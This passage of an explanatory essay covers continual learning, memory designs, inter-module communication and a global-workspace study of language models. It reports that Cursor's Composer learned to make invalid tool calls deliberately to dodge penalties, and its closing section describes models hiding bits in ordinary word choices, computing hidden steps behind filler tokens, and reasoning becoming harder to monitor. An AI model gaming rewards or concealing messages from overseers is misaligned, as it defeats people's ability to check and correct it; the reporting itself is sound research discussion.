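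Simulation could test the data explanation more directly. Infobae reports that Gemini 4 Argon builds a digital copy of a filmed scene and generates thousands of practice attempts in it, which Google combines with real demonstrations. If a lack of data is the main obstacle, robots should improve steadily as Google adds simulated practice to an unchanged model. Version 2.5's gains are consistent with this, but Google changed the touch data, the simulations and the model together, so the published results don't show which changes mattered.

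Some robots may also lack a sense of touch, which would help with tasks such as changing a light bulb. A person screws in a bulb largely by feel, backing off when the thread catches. The on-robot model's listed inputs are text, images and the robot's joint readings, with no touch data. More video of people changing bulbs would be a poor substitute for that data, and adding a touch sensor would help little without examples that teach the network to interpret its readings.

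In The Next Web's report, Rao also says that people adjust after one or two mistakes, while robots learn far less efficiently. A robot that fumbles a bulb can try again, and its planner can detect the failure and send a new instruction. But unless the failure causes a lasting change in the system, the robot will approach the task the same way the next day.

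## Memory and learning after training

A system with fixed weights loses information about mistakes and corrections when a session ends, unless that information is stored elsewhere. This matters particularly for a system that combines language, perception and agency, because it keeps getting information through its cameras and actions that no training set contains.

Suppose an assistant tops up a landlord's boilers when their pressure falls below 1 bar. On Monday the basement gauge reads 0.8 bar, and the assistant starts to open the filling valve. The landlord stops it because this gauge reads 0.5 bar too low, and tells it that the true pressure is 1.3. On Friday the gauge reads 0.8 again. If the assistant has learned from the correction, it leaves the valve shut. It should also work out that the boiler does need water when the gauge reads 0.3, since the true pressure is then 0.8, and it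 should still trust the other gauges.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), a study of learning from user corrections, identifies two difficulties. A model can use a correction that is still in its context, but the improvement is lost once the correction leaves the context. A single remark may also imply several changes, each of which applies only under certain conditions.

### Keeping Monday in the context window

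The simplest remedy is to leave Monday's conversation in the context. Each attention layer stores a key vector and a value vector for every token. On Friday, the layer compares a query vector from the new request with all the stored keys and gives the most weight to the values whose keys match best. The assistant needs no separate search and can use the landlord's exact words.

A long context window needs a lot of memory. If a model has 60 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, each made up of 128 two-byte numbers, it needs about 0.25 megabytes per token. A million tokens for a single landlord would take up 246 gigabytes, more than three 80-gigabyte graphics processors can hold. At 30,000 tokens a day, a million-token window would be full after 33 days.

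Models may also use a long context poorly. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in February 2026, Amodei replied that quality can fall if a company trains a model on short contexts and then offers longer ones. He considers longer contexts an engineering problem that doesn't require a research breakthrough.

### Notes and searchable stores

The harness can instead save a note such as "basement gauge reads 0.5 bar low" and load it on Friday. It can load the whole file if there are few notes, or just those whose vectors are closest to that of the current situation if there are many. A note takes up a few dozen tokens, and the landlord can read, correct or delete it.

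Relying on saved notes can fail at several points. The model may write "gauges read low" and then discount readings from every gauge in the building. The search may return notes about damp in the basement and miss the one about the gauge. If the landlord replaces the gauge, the old note becomes harmful.

Some newer memory stores track which notes help. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) describes MEMCRYST, which saves episodes and condenses recurring ones into written skills. It also counts how often each fact is supplied and how often the task then succeeds, and uses these counts to adjust what it retrieves. The model's weights don't change. A note about a gauge that no longer exists should gradually lose influence, though perhaps only after the system has made several mistakes.

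A store can help a frozen model a great deal. *Learning on the Job* (2026) lists results for 23 difficult tasks, each attempted four times. Mistral Large succeeded in 2 of 92 attempts without a store and in 23 with one, while Claude Sonnet 5 went from 13 to 19. These tasks are part of a longer series, so the overall gains may differ.

### A small set of added weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) puts the lesson into weights but leaves the original ones alone. It replaces a weight matrix W with

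W + BA,

where training changes only the thin matrices B and A. If W is 4,000 by 4,000, it has 16 million values. With a rank of 16, B is 4,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,000, so together they have 128,000 values, less than 1% as many. On Friday the assistant has nothing to look up, because its computation already passes through the added weights. But nobody can read the correction there or delete it as easily as a note.

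O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested how long a model retains facts trained into its weights. They taught a model with 4 billion weights 20 invented facts, one after another, merging each LoRA update into the main weights before training the next. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The test questions required the model to use the facts as well as state them, for example by working out whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen.

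When each lesson repeated a fact in two fixed formats, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts after the last lesson. When each lesson used 24 varied examples, such as rewordings, questions and consequences, it correctly answered 46%. The original model scored 91% with the relevant fact in its prompt. Its answers were marked more leniently, with credit also given for stating the fact without using it properly, but this difference is unlikely to explain a 45-point gap.

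A second experiment showed that retention depended mainly on how varied the later lessons were. The researchers taught the model one fact and then ten others. It retained 44% to 48% accuracy on the first fact if the later lessons were varied and 8% to 9% if they were repetitive, however the first fact had been taught. An assistant could therefore lose Monday's correction because of how it was taught about a leaking tap on Wednesday.

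Some knowledge of a forgotten fact sometimes remained in the weights even though the model could no longer use it to answer questions. In 54 cases, the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact but typically retained 69% of the increase in the probability it gave to a sentence stating that fact.

Keeping a separate LoRA set for each lesson doesn't clearly solve this. O'Neill and colleagues also left all the earlier sets active and trained each new one to affect a different part of the computation. Accuracy on questions that required using the facts was 46.7%, compared with 44.4% without that constraint. The harness could instead load only the set that fits the case, but it would have to find that set, just as it has to find the right notes.

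### Catastrophic forgetting

Training can also change the model's main weights. Doing so leaves the most room for new skills but also puts the most existing knowledge at risk. The same weights contribute to many abilities, and training on Monday's correction adjusts them only to reduce the error on that correction. If the change harms the assistant's French, nothing in the training data corrects the damage. Researchers call a sudden loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

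Developers can prevent much of it by mixing old examples into the new training data, but the amount of old material to rehearse keeps growing. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which needs no rehearsal. Hassabis, who still counts continual learning among the missing pieces, was one of the authors. After learning task A, the network learns task B by minimising

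L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)².

L_B is the loss on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,ᵢ is its value after training on task A. Fᵢ, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how sharply the old task's loss would rise if that weight moved. λ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. The penalty keeps each weight near its old value, with a stronger pull on the weights that matter most to the old task.

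Suppose two weights start at zero, with F₁ = 100 and F₂ = 1, and any pair that adds up to 1 solves the new task. Plain training moves both to 0.5, which adds ½(100 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25) = 12.6 to the old task's estimated loss. If the new task's loss, L_B, is half the squared error and λ is 0.01, EWC moves the first weight to about 0.01 and the second to 0.98. These weights add up to 0.99, so they nearly solve the new task, and they add only 0.49 to the old task's estimated loss.

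Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels they had shuffled differently for each task. With plain training, the networks forgot earlier tasks. When all weights were held near their old values equally strongly, the networks forgot less but couldn't learn the new task properly. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) avoided both problems. The networks also learned ten Atari games in sequence. Human-level play on all ten would have earned the maximum total score of 10. Plain training stayed below 1, while EWC learned several games. A 2025 replication with the same title, by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and found that it makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

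For a language model, "task A" is everything it has learned so far, which makes Fᵢ, the importance of each weight to that task, much harder to estimate well. Each new round of training also adds penalties for changing weights, so later rounds have less freedom to change them. Retaining old knowledge isn't enough, because accumulated updates also change how effectively a model can learn from later experience, as *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) points out.

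### Changing only a few memory slots

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) chose which weights to train for each lesson. They replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots, each with a trainable key and value. For each token, four lookups find 32 slots each, so any one answer leaves most of the memory unused.

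Some slots are useful for almost all text, and changing them would damage general abilities. The method therefore trains only the slots with the highest scores on

[c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] × log[(|B| + 1) / (n(i) + 1)].

Here c(i) is how often the current lesson uses slot i, and n(i) is how many of the |B| batches in a sample of ordinary text use that slot (|B| is 1,000 in the main experiments). A slot that receives 1% of the lesson's lookups but appears in every ordinary batch scores zero. A slot that receives 0.1% but appears in only nine ordinary batches scores about 0.0046, so the method would train the second slot first.

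The researchers taught the model 1,000 facts in sequence and changed at most 500 slots per step. The table shows how much its score fell on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions unrelated to those facts.

| Training method | Fall in score on other questions |
|---|---|
| Full finetuning (all weights) | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 11% |

The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the others. When the model learned from 1,824 passages of Wikipedia articles, all three methods scored the same on the target questions, but the sparse one forgot much less. Part of its advantage on the facts came from a simpler optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. That optimizer reduced forgetting for the other methods too, but they then learned less. Lin and colleagues report that the sparse method still forgot less when all the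 methods used the same optimizer.

Most existing models don't have such a memory. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds one to models that are already trained. It reports that they learned quickly with minimal forgetting, whereas full finetuning taught them little and severely damaged their mathematical reasoning. But Lin and colleagues tested only factual learning, and they concede that a searchable store is the natural solution for that today. Their larger aim, for agents to improve at skills such as programming, remains untested.

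### Titans and Nested Learning

Google's *Titans* (2025) adds a small neural network that changes its own weights while the model processes text. The memory network M has to return a value v when it receives a key k. Leaving out a term that carries surprise over from earlier tokens, each update is

M ← (1 − α)M − η∇‖M(k) − v‖².

If M already predicts v well, the gradient is small and M changes little. A surprising input produces a larger change. η sets the size of the update, and α makes old content fade. When the landlord contradicts the gauge, the conflict with the assistant's predictions should cause a large change in M. That change will help on Friday only if the software saves M's weights after Monday's session and reloads them.

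Titans handled inputs of more than 2 million tokens and did better than standard transformers with the same context window. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation, confirmed that the memory recovers information lost when a long input is split into chunks. However, updating the memory while the rest of the network was frozen did not produce meaningful learning. The robots with a frozen backbone had a similar problem, which suggests that developers can't simply attach a learning memory to a finished model.

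*Nested Learning* (2025), also from Google, extends the idea with a continuum memory system, which updates different blocks of weights at different frequencies. A fast block might change every few hundred tokens and a slow one every million, so Monday's correction could take effect quickly without disturbing the assistant's grammar. Google's prototype, Hope, combines this system with a version of Titans that modifies its own update rule.

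Hope did better than a standard transformer on language modelling and common-sense tests, according to IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*. But Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says in the same article that the results don't solve the problem of forgetting. *Nested Learning* describes forgetting as a natural consequence of compressing experience into a network of limited capacity. On this view, designers can influence what a network forgets but can't stop it from forgetting.

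### A product that changes its weights from use

At least one commercial system already learns from its users. Composer is the programming model in Cursor, an AI code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, converts their reactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights, checks for regressions and releases the new version.

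In a comparison between versions, 2.28% more of the model's edits remained in users' code, and 3.13% fewer users sent a dissatisfied follow-up. The gains are small and Cursor measured them itself, but they come from real users. Training on these rewards also produced unwanted behavior in Composer. Cursor originally discarded attempts with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by making an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits.

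This kind of learning would hardly help the landlord on Friday. Her correction would be one weak signal among billions, and the update would have to work for every other user too. Cursor combines so much data because its reward signal is noisy. An assistant that learned only from her would have very little data, since it can't repeat Monday eight times and compare the results. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem of learning online from real situations that an agent can experience only once.

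### Are notes enough?

Amodei told Patel that broad training combined with learning in context might suffice for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He said a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. His best example is programming, where a model can read into its context code that a new employee might need six months to understand. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. In the same article, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that AI would transform the world even if it never learned continually.

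Patel disagrees with Amodei, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, has sided with Patel. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code serves as an external memory. His video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's, and he has found no comparable way to help a language model improve at such work. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) makes a more technical version of the objection. An agent can save skills as text or code, but it still relies on the model's frozen weights to combine them in new ways. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik would go further and add a controller that decides when a system should learn by watching and when by acting, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*.

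Anthropic's Amodei also thought continual learning had a good chance of being solved within one or two years, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) provides the most direct comparison. It tested eight methods on the same sequences of tasks, mostly with an 8-billion-weight model. Among these methods, GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, and ACE maintains a written playbook. SDFT changes the weights but keeps the model's answers close to its previous version's, and GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning.

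| What changed | Written instructions | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated tasks in turn | GEPA learned the second quickly, then lost almost all the gain during the third | SDFT ended at or above its starting level on all three |
| Facts in Wikipedia | GEPA gained most on changed facts but lost accuracy on unchanged ones | SDFT's score on unchanged facts halved; GRPO improved slightly without such a loss |
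| Weak trends in company filings | GEPA and ACE got worse at predicting later years | SDFT improved on later years; GRPO got worse |
| Chains of three actions in Gmail | ACE raised success from 32.4% to 46.5% | Training on a stronger agent's successes raised it from 0% to 40.0% |

The Gmail row can't show which approach is better, because ACE used a model four times as large. The other rows show that a system can forget even when its weights don't change, because it can delete a useful instruction when it rewrites its instructions. They also support Patel's position on skills and gradual trends, where changing the weights gave the best results.

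But the written methods in this study compress everything into one prompt or playbook. The study didn't test a large searchable store that keeps each experience separately, or a model given a million tokens of history, so it doesn't refute Amodei. For single facts, O'Neill and colleagues' results strongly support him, because a sentence in the prompt worked far better than any method they used to write the fact into the weights. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) extends the question to agents with bodies, where the case for weights should be strongest because people find practised movements hard to put into words. The study fixed its hypotheses in advance, and its title favours the external store.

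The two approaches can also work together. *ENGRAM* (2026) keeps new experience in an external store and addresses when to train it into the weights and when to delete the original record. In the boiler example, the gauge's error could stay in a note, because it concerns a single gauge that the landlord may replace next month. A better general method for detecting faulty gauges would be worth training into the weights.

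### What learning does to the other parts

When one part of a joined system learns, the others may no longer work with it. Suppose a vision encoder represents a low needle as the vector (1, 0), and an adapter has learned to use the first number. After an update, the encoder represents the same needle as (0.6, 0.8). The encoder has lost no information about the needle, but the adapter now receives only 60% of the signal. V-JEPA 2's predictor would have a similar problem if its encoder changed, because it learned to predict the vectors of one frozen encoder. If a store of notes uses vectors from an encoder that has since changed, the harness would have to encode every note again. Knowledge insulation protects a language model from a newly attached action expert, but it doesn't protect the expert from later changes to the language model.

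Developers could retrain the connections after each update, or train all the parts together. Both require more training, and the second loses much of the advantage of having separate parts.

Safety tests become outdated in the same way. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in deployed models is "loss of certification", because benchmark reports, safety reviews and integration tests all refer to one fixed version. Goodhart also says that trust in current AI relies on static weights, and that a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users. If Cursor released a new version every five hours, a two-week safety review would describe a model that was 67 versions out of date. Cursor's automated checks can catch a drop in known skills, but are less likely to catch a new behavior that nobody has thought to test for.

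*In-Cell Learning* proposes weight updates that leave the released file unchanged. This may preserve compatibility with other software, but the updated model can still behave in ways that the original tests didn't cover. So can a frozen model with a growing collection of notes. If someone plants a false note about the gauge, it may lead the assistant to flood the basement even though its weights haven't changed since it passed the test, but the landlord can at least find and delete the note.

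## How the parts pass information to one another

The form of the messages between parts is a design choice that affects what the system can do and how well a person can check it. The landlord can find a false note about her gauge because the assistant stores its notes in English. She couldn't interpret the list of numbers that a vision encoder passes to a language model, although the list may hold far more information.

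### Text and vectors as channels

The capacity of a channel is the number of bits it can carry, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. A model that picks one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 sends at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. Matching that capacity would take nearly 4,000 tokens, and ordinary prose would need many more because readers can guess much of it in advance, and a word that the reader expected with a probability of one half carries only one bit.

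This comparison overstates the advantage of vectors, because a difference between two vectors matters only if the receiver responds to it. Suppose the vector for the tenant's photograph places the boiler's pressure at one of 64 equally likely levels and shows whether the wall is damp, with damp and dry equally likely. If nothing else in the vector affects the language model, the channel delivers only seven of its possible 65,536 bits, and the message "0.6 bar, damp wall" could convey the same information.

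Vectors are most useful when nobody knows in advance which details will matter, as with the damp patch behind the boiler, provided the receiver has learned to use them.

Text has a lower capacity, but any module that handles the language can use it. Two vision encoders trained separately will usually represent the same gauge by different numbers, so replacing one with the other requires a new adapter, but both can write the reading as "0.6 bar". A shared format also saves work as the number of modules grows. Ten modules that translate directly to one another need 90 translators, one for each direction between each pair, whereas a common format needs 20, one for writing and one for reading in each module. If the common format is English, people can also read what the modules send.

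### Three blueprints for coordination

A message format doesn't determine when each part sends a message or which part acts on it. Researchers have proposed several designs for deciding this, but they disagree about where a language model belongs.

CoALA (Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents), which researchers at Princeton published in 2023, puts the LLM at the centre. It borrows its layout from older AI programs such as Soar, in which hand-written rules acted on the contents of a working memory. In CoALA, working memory holds what the agent needs for its current decision. Three long-term stores hold past events (episodic memory), facts (semantic memory) and skills (procedural memory). The skills are stored partly in the LLM's weights and partly in the agent's code. The agent can act on the outside world, retrieve information from a long-term store, reason about what is in working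 memory, or write new information to a long-term store.

These actions take place in a repeating decision cycle. For the landlord's boiler, the agent might retrieve the note about the faulty gauge, propose opening the valve or leaving it shut, evaluate both options and select one. It then carries out the choice, adds the result to working memory and starts again. The software assembles a prompt from working memory for each call to the LLM, so the parts exchange information as text. Coordination can still fail, because it depends on how the LLM uses its prompt. Qian and colleagues wrote perfect predictions into their agents' records, and most of the agents still did worse.

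The paper in which LeCun proposed JEPA in 2022 describes a different arrangement, with six modules:

- Perception estimates the present state of the world.
- The world model predicts how the state will change with each possible action.
- The cost module gives each state a number, which is high for bad states. One part of it is fixed by the designers, and another, the critic, learns to predict future costs.
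- Short-term memory stores states and their costs.
- The actor proposes actions and looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

These modules exchange vectors, which lets the actor calculate how a small change in its action would change the cost. Suppose the world model predicts that opening the valve for a seconds raises the pressure to 0.8 + 0.06a bar, and the cost is the squared distance from 1.4 bar. At a = 0 the slope of the cost is 2 × (−0.6) × 0.06 = −0.072, so opening the valve for longer lowers the cost. By repeatedly calculating the slope through the world model and adjusting the duration, the actor can reach the best value, ten seconds, without trying every duration. It could not calculate this slope if the world model returned only the text "too low" or "too high".

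An LLM has no central role in this plan, though it could translate instructions into goals or describe the results. The configurator has the job that CoALA gives to the LLM, and it is the least developed module. LeCun's blueprint explains in detail how the system would pursue a goal, but it leaves open how the configurator would learn to divide a complex task into subgoals.

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes a human mind with no permanent centre. Specialised processes work in parallel and compete to send a message to all the others. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the difference between local and shared processing with posture, which the brain adjusts unnoticed, and a plan for where to go shopping, which a person can describe and control. In a robot built this way, the sound of escaping water might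 displace the pressure reading and be sent to every part. In response, the arm would stop, the memory would search for earlier leaks and the language model would prepare a warning.

Two neuroscientists turned the theory into a claim about brain circuits. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) explains that they expect workspace neurons to have long fibres that connect distant regions. When a stimulus enters awareness, activity in these regions rises suddenly after about 250 milliseconds, which they call ignition. A stimulus at the threshold enters awareness on some trials and fades on others, with little in between. The workspace also has a very limited capacity, so attending to one thing can delay or prevent awareness of another.

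On this theory, an LLM would be one of several modules that compete to put information into a shared workspace, and one of many that receive it. Builders could use the LLM's context window as the workspace, but then every other module would have to put its contributions into words.

### Should language be the common medium?

The human brain gives some reason not to put language at the centre of an AI system. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues distinguish formal linguistic competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language to do things in the world). Functional competence draws on reasoning, knowledge and social understanding.

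In people, language and reasoning rely on different parts of the brain. Brain scans show a network of regions that responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or understand a computer program. Some people with global aphasia, which destroys nearly all ability to use language, can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect, so these kinds of thought can evidently continue without language.

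An LLM can still be more than a language module. Mahowald and colleagues note that models learn many non-linguistic abilities from text because it carries so much human knowledge. They expect that using language as people do may require separate mechanisms, which developers could build in (architectural modularity) or leave to emerge in training (emergent modularity). Their 2024 judgment that LLMs' functional competence was patchy is less certain now that agents can sometimes do hours of software work. The brain evidence is therefore a reason not to treat fluency as proof of thought, but it isn't enough to classify a network that has learned much more than grammar.

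The philosopher Cameron Buckner accepts that language is only one faculty among several and proposes that it coordinate the others. His paper *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* compares the LLM to inner speech, the silent talk people use to remind themselves of a goal or work through a problem. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought inner speech develops from children's habit of talking aloud to themselves. A child who recites a rhyme about rabbit ears while tying her shoes uses the words to direct her attention and put her movements in order.

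Some experiments suggest that inner speech both accompanies other abilities and connects them. Adults whose language was occupied by repeating distracting sentences had more trouble finding their bearings when they had to combine the shape of their surroundings with other cues.

Inner Monologue, a robot system from Google, passes information between its parts as text. An object recogniser describes the scene, a success detector reports whether the last action worked, and an LLM reads both reports and writes the next instruction. When asked to put coloured blocks into bowls of a different colour, the LLM listed which block should go where and then followed the list. When the researchers gave the system a block that was too heavy and told it why the attempt had failed, the LLM proposed finding a lighter one. Buckner reports that Inner Monologue outperformed two other control systems. As in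 any system joined by calls, however, the LLM could use only what the other modules had put into words.

Some evidence also suggests that inner speech isn't essential. People who report little or none are worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but not significantly worse at switching between tasks. Some philosophers also doubt that separate mental modules could interpret a broadcast sentence. Buckner thinks AI systems could help settle this dispute, since neural networks are good at translating between formats but may not understand the text well enough to act on it. Driess and colleagues' robot picked up rubbish when it was told to put away a spoon, which shows that a system can receive a sentence without acting on it correctly.

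### A workspace inside a language model

All three blueprints assume that somebody designs the coordination. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looked for signs that training had already produced some of it inside Anthropic's Claude models. Being able to put something into words is the usual sign of conscious access in people, so Gurnee and colleagues started with representations the models could put into words and tested whether these had the other properties of a workspace. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

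Their method relies on the fact that a transformer keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed matrix W_U turns this vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The researchers measured how small changes to the vector h at layer ℓ affect the final vectors at the same position and later ones, then averaged over 1,000 texts:

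J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

Here t is the position of the change and t′ the position of its effect. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then ranks words by

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)),

where norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In a single text, a vector may lead to a word because of some peculiarity of that text. Averaging removes most such accidents and leaves the words that the vector generally disposes the model to say, now or later. Each word thus gets its own direction in the vector space. The J-space consists of the vectors that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can produce together.

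In one test, researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model answered 8, and "spider" ranked high among the words read from the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how far the activation vector extended in the spider and ant directions and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. The model then answered 6, the number of legs on an ant.

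They repeated this with 50 two-step questions. The exchange produced the answer that matched the new concept in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Exchanging the animals took effect in earlier layers than exchanging the answers did, so the model seems to have identified the animal before it computed the number of legs. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the spider direction simply contains some of the answer "8".

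Another test compared the J-space with the rest of what the model represents about a concept. The researchers obtained a vector for the concept by a different method, split it into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each part separately. The table shows how often each swap put the new item among the model's top five choices when it had to name something, and how often it changed the top answer to a two-step question.

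| What the researchers exchanged | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Single-word J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part made up only 6% to 7% of the variation in the first experiment and typically 10% to 15% in the second, yet it accounted for most of the effect in both. The rest of the vector is also used, but these two tasks depend mainly on a small part of what the vector can carry.

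Experiments on counting show what the rest may do. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. The researchers gave the model a passage and three different tasks, then replaced any number in the forties in the J-space with the corresponding number in the sixties.

| Task | Number words in the J-lens | Effect of the replacement |
|---|---|---|
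| Continue the text with the same line width | None | Line breaks stay in the same place |
| State the number of characters | At 20 positions | "46" becomes "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | "F" becomes "S" |

The model had the count in every case, but the count entered the J-space only when the task required the model to report it or use it in an unusual way. This matches the theory's division between routine processing and information that becomes generally available. It also suggests why one part of a joined system may have a skill that the other parts can't use. BAGEL could often solve a problem in words and still fail to draw the answer. A result that never reached a shared format would explain this failure, but nobody has tested BAGEL for it.

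A workspace should make the same content available to many processes. When the researchers replaced France with China in the J-space, the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, animals, months and numbers, such replacements succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, and results were worst for numbers. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

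### How far the resemblance goes

The J-space also has some of the structure the theory predicts. It carries meaningful content from about 38% of the way through the network's layers to about 92%, after which the vectors mainly represent the next word. Within that band, the layers amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. A small group of attention heads, the components that carry information from one token's position to another, specialises in passing J-space content along. When the researchers removed these heads, the model reported a concept they had planted in it 9% of the time, down from 54%. The model's next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they removed random heads.

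The capacity is also small. About 25 word directions are typically active at once, but many of them belong to a single idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, about six of the listed words were present at any time across all layers, and only one or two in a single layer. When a list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

In an early draft of their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache objected that nobody had shown ignition, an abrupt jump in response at a threshold. The researchers then blended the vectors for two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the internal representation changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it jumped from one country to the other at a threshold, much as the brain's response to a faint stimulus does.

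A brain's workspace, however, sustains its contents through loops, while a transformer passes information through its layers only once per token. The transformer can use vectors from earlier positions, but a result from its last layers can return to the first only as a written token, which carries at most about 17 bits. The model can therefore keep thinking for as long as it keeps writing. That would explain another of Gurnee and colleagues' findings. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say, greatly reduced its ability to solve mathematics problems directly. It did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps, because the written steps could hold the intermediate results.

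In the same set of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors raise a doubt that matters more for joined systems. Global workspace theory assumes fairly independent modules that need a way to cooperate. The researchers didn't find such modules, and a language model may instead consist of many circuits that overlap to varying degrees. Such a network could have widely used representations that don't coordinate anything like a separate vision system, planner and motor controller.

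The lens is also incomplete. It has directions only for concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. They also can't explain what causes a representation to enter the J-space, which an engineer would need to know to build such a space. Most of the work comes from the company that makes the models, though Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

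### Can training replace the blueprint?

Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but a general method that makes better use of growing computing power then overtakes the program. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and the general methods he favours are search and learning. For joined systems, the lesson would be to train one large network on everything instead of designing memory stores and configurators.

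Brooks replied the same year that these successes still involved human design. People gave the networks that transformed computer vision a structure that lets them recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, because learning to recognise it separately in every position would be wasteful. People also chose the architecture and prepared the training data.

The J-space offers some support for both views. Nobody designed it, and it was already present in a model trained only to predict text, which is good evidence that coordination can emerge when the training tasks reward it. But the designers of the transformer had already provided ways to share information: a vector that every layer can read and change, and attention, which carries information between positions. Training determined which information the network shared through them.

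Experiments that combine different kinds of data support the same conclusion. In Shukor and colleagues' models, training assigned work to the experts better than people did. But image generation worked better with its own weights, and robots' language models worked better when they were protected from an action expert's errors. It seems reasonable to have people design the channels and let training choose the messages, at least until someone shows that a larger network doesn't need designed channels.

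Training can coordinate only the parts that it changes. If two finished models exchange text and neither is trained further, their cooperation is limited to what each can already do with text. The argument from human psychology, that every capacity strengthens the others, applies only if each part can learn what the others can use. A prediction by Gurnee and colleagues would test how far joint training makes this possible. They suggest that the workspace consists of words because a language model produces only words, so a model that also generates images might develop a visual component in its workspace. The corresponding prediction for a robot would be a workspace that includes intended movements.

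### What an overseer can read

When separate models communicate only through text, an overseer can log every message. If the tenant's system floods the kitchen, she can check whether the vision model misreported the gauge or the planner ignored a correct report. But the log doesn't show why a part sent a particular message. Two models could also learn to give ordinary words private meanings. For example, a harmless-looking report could carry ten hidden bits through ten choices between "shut" and "closed".

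A model's written reasoning is a less complete record, because the network can also use its internal vectors for earlier words. Buckner describes experiments in which researchers trained language models to write meaningless dots before answering. The models then reached 94% to 100% accuracy on artificial tasks that they couldn't solve without the dots. They used the extra positions for calculations that the transcript didn't show.

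OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. If overseers can learn less from a model's written reasoning about what it will do, they have to rely more on other evidence. The harness can still record and restrict tool calls, which show what the agent does even if its reasons are hidden. Developers with access to the weights can also examine the vectors.

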